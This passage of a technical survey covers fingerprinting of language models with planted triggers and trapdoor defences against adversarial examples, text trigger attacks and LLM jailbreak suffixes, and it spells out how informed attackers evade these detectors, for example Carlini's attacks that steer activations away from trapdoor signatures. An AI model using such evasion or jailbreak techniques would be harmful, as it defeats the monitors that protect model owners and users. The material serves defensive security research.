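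Cui and colleagues make a trigger by taking a sentence in a language such as Thai or Bengali, replacing some nouns with words from other languages that are rare in training data, and borrowing grammar from another language. Each word is real, so the mean perplexity is only 96, but hardly anyone would write such a sentence by accident. They found no accidental activations across 12 languages.

Cui and colleagues also expect these triggers to last longer, because most fine-tuning data is in English or another major language and may not change the relevant weights. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure it directly. To mark the model, they calculate a change to selected weights rather than using ordinary training. The change leaves the layer's output the same for a sample of English and Chinese knowledge. They then concentrate it in the directions the model uses for the trigger's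 language.

The next table compares four methods. The same Llama 3 model computed all the perplexities.

| Fingerprint | Perplexity of the triggers | Reported accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,048 | 0% in its own paper, 3% in a later one |
| Chain&Hash | 86 | 0% to 10% |
| DNF, code | 39 | 0.03% for DNF overall |
| DNF, Shakespearean prose | 276 | 0.03% for DNF overall |
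| KinGuard | 15 | No fixed response to activate |

The DNF figure comes from three activations in 10,000 ordinary prompts. Even at this low rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would return the planted response about 300 times daily. The rates for the other two methods come from different studies, so small differences between the rates mean little.

A natural prompt does not help if a thief can find the response without it. Xu and colleagues tested whether this was possible with DNF by giving marked models many very short inputs and watching for the planted responses. They found Instructional Fingerprinting's response every time and those of Chain&Hash in up to half the cases, but never DNF's. However, they knew which responses to look for, whereas a real thief would have to notice that a response was suspicious. That is easier when the response is the Japanese word for hedgehog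 than when it is "Sure".

### Conflicting test results

Each of the 2026 designs does well in its own paper, but the papers disagree about the older methods, even though two of them, DNF and KinGuard, have the same lead author. Both fine-tuned marked models on Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and reported how well the fingerprints survived.

| Fingerprint | DNF paper, Mistral 7B | KinGuard paper, Llama 2 7B | KinGuard paper, Qwen2.5 7B |
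|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Chain&Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF, code | 34% | not tested | not tested |
| DNF, Shakespearean prose | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| KinGuard (different measure) | not tested | 62% | 92% |

Differences in the amount of fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement. The DNF experiment used 5,000 shortened examples, while KinGuard's made two passes over 15,000. But *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tested Llama 2 7B after three passes over 15,000 examples from Dolly, and all the triggers still worked. Fu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning removed neither Instructional Fingerprinting nor Chain&Hash.

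Another possible reason is that the testers planted the fingerprints differently. Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas Xu and colleagues used LoRA for every method in the DNF comparison. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had found that fingerprints planted with LoRA are easier to erase. This could explain why the Chain&Hash fingerprint disappeared in the DNF experiment, but not why the Instructional Fingerprinting one survived.

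KinGuard's percentages are also on a different scale. For the older methods, they measure how often a trigger produced the target response, so an unmarked model would score close to 0%. For KinGuard, they measure how often the model's continuation of a private text scores higher than its continuation of an unrelated one, so chance gives 50%. Xu and colleagues measured 55% for an unmarked Llama 2 model, so the 62% after fine-tuning is only slightly above an unmarked model's score.

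The two papers also report different results for merging. In the DNF experiments, Instructional Fingerprinting withstood merging much better than Chain&Hash, which had largely disappeared once the marked model's share fell to half. In the KinGuard experiments, both fingerprints disappeared quickly. DNF's Shakespearean version worked on at least 97% of triggers in an equal merge with another Mistral model. When the marked model's share was 30%, it worked on 0% with one merging method and 59% with another.

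Small changes to the prompt can also make a fingerprint fail. When Xu and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the characters from the triggers, the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting on Llama 2 dropped to 75% and that of Chain&Hash to 68%, while KinGuard stayed at 100%. Russinovich and colleagues instead had another language model reword the text. Rewording the prompts reduced Chain&Hash's success rate from 99% to 79%, and rewording the answers reduced it to 20%, though two matches out of ten would still be enough for their test. A thief would have to pay to reword every answer, and if the second model were good enough, they could use it instead of the stolen one.

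Cui and colleagues report the most detailed comparison of compression and fine-tuning. On a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, their fingerprints worked on 99.6% of triggers at first, 87.8% after fine-tuning on general instructions, 94.7% after storing each weight in 4 bits, and 17% after deleting the smallest 40% of the weights. They did not test merging. Their figures for rival methods need some caution because the LoRA results for two different models are identical to two decimal places in all seven tests, which would almost never happen in independent experiments.

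The published rankings depend too much on the model and the tester's settings, so an owner choosing a fingerprint should test it on their own model, with the kinds of fine-tuning and merging they expect.

### When several models answer together

Fingerprints can fail even if nobody changes the marked model. Fu and colleagues combined a marked model with two others that did not share its fingerprint. As in Hitaj and Mancini's voting attack on classifiers, the other models outvote the planted response.

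Fu and colleagues tested three kinds of fingerprint, each in six models. When the models agreed on every token, the system suppressed every planted response. When they wrote complete answers and then chose between them, it suppressed 98% of the responses for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain&Hash and 78% for a third method, whose planted responses look more natural. The token-based system did at least as well on ordinary tasks as the best of its three models. However, the operator has to run three models for every answer.

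The overlapping fingerprints by Nasery and colleagues would help if all three models were copies from the same owner, because the copies would share some planted responses, but not if the models came from different companies.

### Comparing probabilities instead of text

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because most services pick each token at random according to its probability. This randomness has a limited effect on some planted fingerprints. With a typical amount of it, Instructional Fingerprinting's dialogue version still produced the target response in 87.5% to 100% of attempts after fine-tuning. Randomness is a greater problem for methods that plant nothing and compare how models normally write, especially if the models reason at length before answering.

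*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities to test whether a suspect service is built on the owner's model. The owner sends ordinary prompts to the service and collects its answers. The owner's model and several public models then each compute the probability they would have given to every token in those answers. A small neural network summarises these probabilities, and the owner checks whether the suspect's pattern is closer to that of their own model than to those of the public ones. The method needs only black-box access to the suspect service, and it also works for models released without a fingerprint.

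Yang and colleagues tested six source models and copies altered by new system prompts, fine-tuning, merging or compression. With a false positive rate of 3%, the method recognised 87% to 100% of the copies of five models, but only 54% of the copies of Llama 3.1. That false positive rate is far too high for a court. Chain&Hash's two-match rule, used for a single round, would falsely implicate fewer than one innocent developer in 20,000. The probability method is better suited to finding suspicious services, which the owner can then test for a planted fingerprint if the model has one.

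## Building trapdoors that catch adversarial inputs

A trapdoor, unlike a watermark, protects a model while it is in use. It draws searches for adversarial examples to a weakness that the defender can monitor. Shan and colleagues compare it to a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract intruders.

Researchers had tried training models on adversarial examples, hiding the information that attackers use in their search, and looking for statistical oddities in incoming data, but stronger attacks later defeated or weakened each defence. Shan and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible in practice to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, so they tried to use decoys to influence which ones attackers find.

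### An easier route to the wrong label

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker measures the loss for the label "speed limit", which is high at first, and changes the pixels slightly in a direction that lowers it. After enough steps, the label changes. Each step follows only the local slope of the loss, so the search usually ends at a nearby minimum, even if there are others elsewhere.

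In an ordinary network, these valleys are accidents of training, and the defender does not know where they are. A trapdoor is meant to add a large valley that a search can easily reach from almost any image. The defender knows how the network's neurons behave in this valley and can check every incoming image for that behaviour.

In the basic scenario, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, but not the training data or the detector that checks inputs. The attacker also does not know about the trapdoor.

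### Planting a trapdoor and recording its signature

The defender starts by choosing a label to protect and a pattern of random noise. The pattern is blended faintly into some training images. For each pixel and colour channel, the new value is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ,

where x is the original value, δ is the value in the pattern, and m sets how much of the pattern shows. Shan and colleagues set m to 0.1 inside a small square and to 0 everywhere else. They call the value 0.1 the mask ratio. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. To protect a single label, they used a square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, which covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. A faint pattern suits the purpose because attackers look for small changes.

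The defender then trains the network as in BadNets, with the protected label as the target label. The trapdoors in the experiments had a backdoor success rate of at least 97%. The network needs enough examples to learn the pattern. For traffic signs, detection failed when there were fewer than about three altered images for every 100 normal ones. For its main tests on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the paper gives this ratio as 0.1 in one place and 0.5 in another.

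After training, the defender records how the network responds to the trapdoor. Let g(x) be the neuron activation vector for input x, taken from the layer just before the network computes its final probabilities. The trapdoor signature is

S = average of g(x + Δ),

where x + Δ is an image with the trapdoor added. The average runs over many images that the network would not otherwise give the protected label.

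The detector then compares each incoming image with the signature by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the signature is (4, 0, 3). An input with activations (8, 1, 6) has a similarity of 0.995, because the same neurons are active in nearly the same proportions. An input with activations (1, 5, 0) has a similarity of 0.16.

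The detector checks activations because an attacker's search may find a change to the pixels that differs from the planted square but has almost the same effect inside the network. A filter that looked only for the square would miss that change.

The choice of layer made little difference. In the traffic-sign network, signatures from any layer after the first two detected more than 96% of the adversarial examples in a test with one attack. About 900 randomly chosen neurons from those later layers were also enough.

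### Setting the threshold

The detector flags an image if its similarity to the signature exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender measures the similarity for images known to be normal and decides what share of them the detector may wrongly flag. For a share of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these values, so 50 out of 1,000 normal images would lie above it.

This method needs no adversarial examples, so the defender does not have to guess which attack to expect. But it controls false positives only for images like those in the sample. If a traffic-sign classifier's threshold comes from daytime photographs, the false positive rate may be different at night. A very low rate also requires a large sample, since at 0.1% only ten of 10,000 images would lie above the threshold.

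### Protecting every label

A trapdoor for one label does not protect the others, because an attacker who wants a different wrong label will search for a different valley. To protect every label, the defender plants a separate trapdoor for each and trains the network to minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ × Σ L(f(x + Δₜ), t),

where the sum runs over every label t except the correct label y, and Δₜ is the trapdoor for t.

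The trapdoors need to produce different activity inside the network, or their signatures would be hard to tell apart. Shan and colleagues therefore built each trapdoor from five 3-by-3-pixel squares, placed at random in the image and each filled with its own random noise. For face photographs, which have a higher resolution, the squares were 21 pixels wide.

The detector needs only one comparison per image. After the network labels the image, the detector compares the activations with the trapdoor signature for that label. If the label is "speed limit", for instance, the detector uses only the speed-limit trapdoor's signature and threshold.

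Planting the trapdoors took at most 50% more training. The traffic-sign and face networks needed 30 passes through the data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes. Even in the face network, which had 1,283 trapdoors, each trapdoor produced its intended label on at least 97% of the images containing it.

### Detection of attackers who are unaware of the trapdoors

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on handwritten digits from MNIST, German traffic signs from GTSRB, everyday objects from CIFAR-10, and faces from YouTube videos. They used six standard attacks, each aiming for a chosen wrong label. FGSM changes the image in a single step, and PGD takes many small ones. CW and ElasticNet search for the smallest possible change. BPDA works around layers that hide which way to change the image, and SPSA finds that direction by trying random changes. Without the detector, nearly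 all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether or not the network had trapdoors.

The table shows the lowest detection rate among the six attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with all labels protected | Lowest detection rate, one label protected | Lowest detection rate, all labels protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
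| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

The detector caught at least 93.8% of the attacks when one label was protected and at least 94.0% when all labels were. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. Shan and colleagues suspect that trapdoors begin to interfere with each other when there are many of them, and suggest replacing patterns that clash.

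A comparison with networks that had no trapdoors supports their explanation. In those networks, adversarial and normal images were about equally similar to images containing the pattern. In the networks with trapdoors, the adversarial images were clearly more similar than the normal ones, so planting the pattern had changed what the attacks found.

They also compared trapdoors with three earlier detectors. One of these, LID, looks for unusual geometry in the network's activations. Its average detection rate was between 85% and 92%, depending on the task, compared with 97% or 98% for trapdoors. When the CW attack searched for examples that the network would misclassify with high confidence, LID's detection rate fell below 2%, while the trapdoors' stayed at 97% or more. Shan and colleagues think that a search for high confidence is more likely to continue past shallow valleys to the planted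 one.

### Why most alarms can be false

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are adversarial, as well as on the detection rate. A detection rate of 94% therefore does not mean that an alarm is 94% likely to be real.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images and one in 1,000 is adversarial. Of the 100 adversarial images, the detector flags 94. Of the 99,900 normal images, it flags 5%, or 4,995. Only 94 of the 5,089 alarms are real, which is about 2%. In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and q the false positive rate, the share of real alarms is

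p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × q).

Catching all 100 adversarial images would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. A stricter threshold would raise that share more by reducing false positives. At a false positive rate of 2%, Shan and colleagues' detector still caught at least 88.3% of the attacks when all labels were protected.

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Real alarms at 5% false positives and 94% detection | Real alarms at 2% false positives and 88.3% detection |
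|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Security researchers had already met this problem in intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a system detected every intrusion, it would still need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% would be real, so the share of real alarms depends far more on false positives than on missed intrusions. Axelsson expected staff who see mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

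A service should therefore not treat a single alarm from a trapdoor as proof of an attack. If it rejected every flagged image, it would turn away one normal image in 20. An alarm is more useful for triggering a simple second check. A face-recognition system at an office entrance, for example, could ask for a badge, which would delay about one employee in 20. A car that reads traffic signs has no such easy fallback, and about one sign in 20 would set off a false alarm.

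A service can also combine several alarms from the same user. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker who sends five adversarial images, and everyone else sends five normal ones. If the service investigates only users with at least three flagged images, about 46% of the users it investigates will be attackers. This assumes that false alarms are independent. But one person's photographs often come from the same camera and show similar scenes, so an innocent user who triggers one false alarm may well trigger more.

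Finally, the base rate can change. During a sustained attack, one input in ten might be adversarial, and two thirds of the alarms would then be real. The share of inputs that trigger an alarm would also rise from about 5% to 14%, so a sudden increase could itself be a useful warning.

### What the two theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support their design with two theorems. The first concerns a trapdoor Δ for the label t that works with probability at least 1 − μ on any image that the network does not already label t. Let A(x) be the attacker's altered version of image x. If

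cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1,

then the network gives A(x) the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. With a trapdoor that works 97% of the time, for example, an altered image that closely resembles a trapdoored one inside the network will also succeed at least 97% of the time.

The proof uses the fact that the last part of the network receives only the activations, so two inputs with almost the same activations should get almost the same output. The proof is loose in treating activation vectors with high cosine similarity as nearly equal, because cosine similarity compares only their directions. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 3) and (40, 0, 30) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, though the second is ten times as long.

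The second theorem covers an attacker who starts from different images than the defender used to plant the trapdoor. Let ρ be the total variation distance between the two image distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The guarantee falls to 1 − (μ + ρ), which is 92% for μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05. If the attacker's images come from a very different source, ρ can be close to 1 and the guarantee disappears. Shan and colleagues conclude that defenders should plant trapdoors with a large and varied set of images.

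Both theorems show that an adversarial input will fool the network if it resembles the trapdoor. A defender needs the reverse, that any input which fools the network will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on their experiments to show that the six attacks usually do. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review from 2020, claims more than the theorems prove when it states that the attacker "will have little choice" but to produce trapped examples.

 

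Some evidence suggests that a network with trapdoors keeps some of its natural weaknesses, which would let an attacker who finds one avoid the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for ordinary networks on versions of the same networks with trapdoors. At most 3% produced the intended wrong label, so planting a trapdoor seemed to remove most of the natural weaknesses. But *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transferred well from an ordinary network to one with trapdoors. The two experiments may have counted success differently, since Shan and colleagues required the attacker's chosen label and not just any error.

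A general result also gives reason to doubt that six attacks can represent all possible ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of a normal one. Given an image altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier uses the detector's label unless the detector rejects the image. In that case, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

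The search would take too long to be practical, but the proof can be used to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. The main reason was that most designers had tested a few fixed attacks and concluded that their detectors would stop all attacks.

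Trapdoors were not among the 14, but the same check works for them. It subtracts a model's ordinary errors, false positives and missed attacks from 100%. On CIFAR-10 with all labels protected, ordinary errors are 13.1%, false positives are 5%, and missed attacks are at most 2.7% for the four attacks that change each pixel by no more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. That leaves 79.2%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data reached about 79% for changes half as large. If no attack were stronger than these four, adding a few faint squares to the training images would have matched the best result from years of work on robust classifiers. It is more likely that stronger attacks exist, especially for an attacker who knows about the trapdoors.

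### Trapdoors made of words

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) adapted trapdoors to text classifiers to stop UniTrigger, an attack that searches for a short phrase that produces a chosen wrong label when added to almost any text. In one example, putting "zoning zoombie" before "this movie is awesome" makes a classifier label the review as negative. On one network for film reviews, two-word phrases reduced accuracy to below 2%.

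The DARCY defence plants words that an attacker's search for adversarial phrases is likely to find. To protect the label "positive", the defender might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews, label them positive and include them in the training data. An attacker looking for a phrase that makes negative reviews look positive should find these words or similar ones.

The choice of words matters more than the choice of noise in an image, because words already have meanings. The word "awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the label "positive", since the network would have to learn that it means the opposite of what it means elsewhere. DARCY therefore gives each candidate word w a score,

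Σ sim(h(w + x), C),

where w + x is a text with the word added, h is the output of the network's last layer, and C is the average of that output for one of the other labels. The sum runs over texts that do not have the protected label and over all the other labels. A low score means that the word moves texts away from the other labels, so DARCY chooses the candidate with the lowest score.

The defender first trains the network for one pass through the data, so that the scores are meaningful, and then chooses one word at a time for each label. Each candidate must be close in meaning to the words already chosen for the same label and far from those chosen for other labels. Otherwise, two similar words could pull the network towards different labels. To save time, DARCY scores only a random sample of the candidates. Finding five words for each label took 14 seconds for a set of film reviews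 and 96 seconds for a larger set of news articles. Words chosen at random sometimes worked too, but in some tests they made the classifier much less accurate on normal text.

DARCY also replaces the signatures and thresholds with a separate detector, a small neural network that uses the classifier's last layer to estimate the probability that a text contains an attack phrase. The defender trains it on normal texts and texts with trapdoor words. One detector covers every trapdoor, so the defender does not have to set a threshold for each. Searching for the planted words would not be enough, because an attacker may find a related word that has the same effect.

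Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four text collections and three kinds of network: a recurrent network (RNN), which reads words in order; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short word patterns; and BERT, a larger language model. The table shows the share of attacks detected, then the false positive rate, when each label had five trapdoors and the attackers did not know about the defence.

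| Text collection | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.5%, 1.0% | 100%, 1.1% | 100%, 4.0% |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 96.0%, 1.2% | 100%, 1.5% | 100%, 6.2% |
| Sentences rated for sentiment | 100%, 0.8% | 99.3%, 2.4% | 100%, 1.6% |
| News articles in four classes | 99.8%, 6.8% | 100%, 11.0% | 95.4%, 0.1% |

The paper puts the average false positive rate below 1%, but these figures average 3.1%. With one trapdoor per label, the average is 2.3%. Detection is less reliable with BERT, falling to 78.7% for news articles.

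A simpler defence that plants no trapdoors did almost as well on three of the four collections. The defender runs UniTrigger against their own network several times and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. This detected at least 87.5% of the attacks there, but only 37% to 68% on the fourth collection, the sentences rated for sentiment. Le and colleagues explain that this collection gives the attack many more weaknesses to exploit, so running it a few times will not find them all. Trapdoors therefore help most when a network has too many natural weaknesses to list.

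DARCY's results apply mainly to the attack it was built for. Peng, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Bypassing DARCY Defense* that its detection was much weaker against an attack designed to evade it, and no better than chance against three attacks that alter each text individually.

### Trapdoors in large language models

*Snare* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some attackers use a program to search for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. There are far too many possible suffixes for a defender to list.

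Snare plants 100 rare tokens as bait. The defender fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that a suffix looks more promising to the search program when it contains one of these tokens. The training also keeps harmful answers unlikely after such a suffix and encourages a harmless reply that does not look like a refusal. Many attack programs stop as soon as the model no longer refuses, so they may report success when they have failed. If an attack succeeds, the defender can look for the planted tokens in the prompt.

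Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models, with 100 harmful requests for each combination. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. With Snare, they succeeded in 124 of 1,500 cases, or 8.3%, and the defender could trace 109 of these by their tokens. The other 15, or 1% of all attempts, succeeded without being traceable. Most of the improvement came from attacks failing outright rather than from tracing.

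The 87.9% tracing rate also depends heavily on one attack, which accounted for 91 of the 124 successful jailbreaks and left traces every time. The defender could trace only 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four attacks, or 55%.

On two of the models, an average of 0.23% of normal texts exceeded the threshold, a much lower false alarm rate than with image trapdoors. If one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak and the defender could trace 87.9% of them, about 28% of the alarms would be real. The third model splits text into tokens differently, so the defender had to search for strings of characters instead. Its false alarm rate was 4.95%, and at the same jailbreak rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

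## Testing trapdoors against attackers who know about them

The trapdoors for images caught 94% or more of most attacks, but those attackers did not know that the network had trapdoors. The method is public, so anyone who suspects a trapdoor can try to avoid it, although a defender can keep the particular pattern secret and replace it if it leaks. A fair test therefore lets the attacker know how the defence works.

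Many earlier defences failed when tested against attackers who knew about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detectors and found that even attackers who knew nothing about the detectors could fool many of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies had shown to be ineffective.

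Shan and colleagues distinguish three attackers, all of whom have the network and its weights.

| Attacker | Name in the paper | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Static | None |
| Aware | Skilled | The network may have trapdoors, and the detector examines neuron activations |
| Fully informed | Oracle | Also the shape, position and intensity of each trapdoor, and therefore its signature |

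### Attacks on a cleaned or copied network

An attacker can remove the trapdoors from their own copy of the network, search that copy for adversarial examples, and send any they find to the defender's network. This works only if the examples transfer. Shan and colleagues tried several versions of this attack, and all failed.

Pruning damaged the network too much, lowering its accuracy on normal images by more than 32%, whereas pruning away some early backdoors had lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. It also moved the boundaries between classes, so fewer than 4.67% of the adversarial examples found on the pruned network fooled the original.

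Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label with an unusually small trigger, missed every trapdoor when all labels had trapdoors, because every label then had a small trigger. A network with a trapdoor for only one label does not have this protection.

An attacker can also train a copy on the network's answers to queries. Shan and colleagues tested this on a traffic-sign network with one protected label. The attacker has to send images close to the boundaries between classes, because the copy must reproduce those boundaries for its adversarial examples to transfer. The copy also learned the trapdoor from the answers to these queries, so the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples made on the copy, at a false positive rate of 5%. Watermarks, in contrast, often disappear during model extraction because the attacker uses normal queries, whose answers contain no information about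 the triggers.

A fully informed attacker can retrain the network to ignore the trapdoor. Retraining cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The detector then caught only 7.42% of the adversarial examples made on the retrained traffic-sign network, barely more than its false positive rate. But at most 6.7% of the examples made on retrained networks produced the intended label on the defended networks. Shan and colleagues suspect that the two have different weaknesses because a defended network learns patterns that the retrained one lacks.

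These attackers all searched for adversarial examples on a different network from the one they wanted to fool. They had the defended network, so they could have searched it directly for examples that avoid the trapdoor.

### Avoiding the trapdoor

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested trapdoors against attackers who know about them. He kept the original limit on distortion, which allows each pixel to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

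He measured the detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. This is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Against existing attacks, the trapdoor detector's lowest AUC had been 0.97.

The attacker must make the network mislabel an image and keep the image's activations from resembling the trapdoor signature. Carlini first combined these two goals in a single score and searched for images that did well on it, which reduced the AUC to 0.46. He could not explain why the same formula had failed for Shan and colleagues. Their strongest attack had left the AUC at 0.76, even with a distortion limit 6.3 times as large.

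An attack that optimizes a combined score can use up the permitted distortion on one goal. It may, for example, move an image's activations far from the signature while the model still labels the image correctly. Carlini's second attack therefore worked on one goal at a time and avoided steps that would undo progress on the other. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, meaning that in 98% of random pairs, the normal image resembled the trapdoor more than the adversarial one did. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacks.

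A defender might respond by also flagging images with unusually low similarity to the signature. But the attacker could then aim for the level of similarity that a typical normal image has.

The work took Carlini two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to the final attack.

### Why a signature can be avoided

For each label, the detector checks whether the activations point in one known direction, but activations in many other directions can lead to the same label. Suppose the score for "speed limit" is the sum of three neurons' activations, and the trapdoor signature is (4, 0, 3), with a score of 7. An image with activations (0, 7, 0) has the same score, but its cosine similarity to the signature is 0. A real layer has many more neurons, which allows many more of these alternative directions. Carlini's results show that small changes to an image are enough to produce such activations.

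The theorems by Shan and colleagues do not rule this out, since they cover only inputs that resemble the trapdoor.

Keeping the signature secret did not stop attackers either. A trapdoor is meant to draw ordinary attacks towards its signature, so an attacker can estimate the signature by running an ordinary attack on several images and averaging the resulting activations. The estimate is more accurate when the trapdoor attracts attacks more strongly. In the example above, three attacks might give (8, 1, 6), (4, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 10). Their average, (8, 0.33, 6), has a similarity of more than 0.999 to the secret signature. The attacker can then search for adversarial images whose activations have low similarity to this estimate.

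Carlini also argues more generally that the detector can catch at most half of attacks if the attacker can make two adversarial versions of an image whose activations are perpendicular, and picks one at random. This is true only if the similarity threshold is above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between two perpendicular directions has that similarity to both.

### Checking random neurons

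Carlini worked with Shan and colleagues before they published the final version of their paper, which reports the attacks and two possible remedies: planting several trapdoors for each label, and comparing only a random sample of neurons with the signature. An attacker who narrowly avoids matching the full signature may still match it on the sample, and the defender can easily change the sample.

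On MNIST, the fully informed attacker succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence. Checking a random 5% of the neurons reduced this to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference by themselves, but when they were combined with random sampling, an attacker who had to estimate the signatures succeeded less than 40% of the time.

Each of these figures comes from only 50 attacks, ten on each of five networks, so a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. There is also reason to expect a stronger attack to do better, because a random sample usually resembles the whole. An image whose activations are far from the full signature will probably be far from it on most samples too. Shan and colleagues call their results preliminary, and Carlini did not test the amended defence in his paper.

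Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, tested the version with random neurons on CIFAR-10. They used two attacks, selective and orthogonal, that work on either fooling the network or evading the detector at each step. Only the orthogonal attack avoids steps that would undo progress on the other goal. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector did not flag it.

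| Attack | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 levels | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | About 2.5 | 2% | Not reported |
| Selective | About 2.5 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Orthogonal | About 2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Selective | About 8 | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal | About 8 | 100% | 92% |

Even if the detector had been set to reject half of all normal images, it would have missed more than nine in ten orthogonal attacks. Against FGSM, a simple one-step attack, it had an AUC of 0.994, so testing it with FGSM alone would have made it look almost perfect. The new attacks took a few minutes to run on one graphics processor. Shan and his co-authors confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

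Bryniarski and colleagues showed that randomly sampling neurons does not protect the network once the attacker has direct access to the detector. Because they gave the attacker this access, their results do not establish how well the attack would work if the defender kept changing the sample and kept each choice secret.

The orthogonal attack also defeated three other detectors that nobody had broken before. This fits Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of size ε, so robust detection is possible in principle. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it.

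### Informed attacks on text trapdoors

Le and colleagues tested DARCY, their trapdoor defence for text classifiers, against attackers with different levels of knowledge. An attacker who knew about the trapdoors but had no access to the detector ran the phrase search ten times, treated the results as likely trapdoors, and trained a substitute detector on them. The attacker then searched for phrases that the substitute would miss.

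With one trapdoor per label, the real detector caught almost none of these attacks. With more than five, it caught about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it caught over 98%. Some attackers skipped the most promising words, which are the most likely to be bait. Stopping them reliably took up to 30 trapdoors per label.

Extra trapdoors helped more here than for images because the attacker's phrase search kept finding the same few trapdoors and revealed little about the others. But when the attacker had the detector and could search for phrases the detector missed, detection fell sharply however many trapdoors there were.

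### Traps for people who copy models

Later researchers have used honeypots against other kinds of attack. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one against model extraction. It alters the probabilities that an image classifier returns, so that anyone who trains a copy on them also trains a backdoor into the copy.

The owner cannot put a trigger into the thief's training images, because the thief chooses them. Wang and colleagues therefore use a single adversarial pattern that changes the labels of many different images. They replace the classifier's last layer with a "honeypot layer" and repeat three steps:

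1. Train a small simulated copy on the honeypot layer's answers.
2. Adjust the pattern so that it pushes the copy towards a target label.
3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it gives normal answers on normal images and the target label when the pattern is present.

The third step minimises

average of L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), t),

where F is the original classifier, H is the classifier with the honeypot layer, δ is the pattern and t is the target label. The owner needs neither the original training data nor a full retraining of the model.

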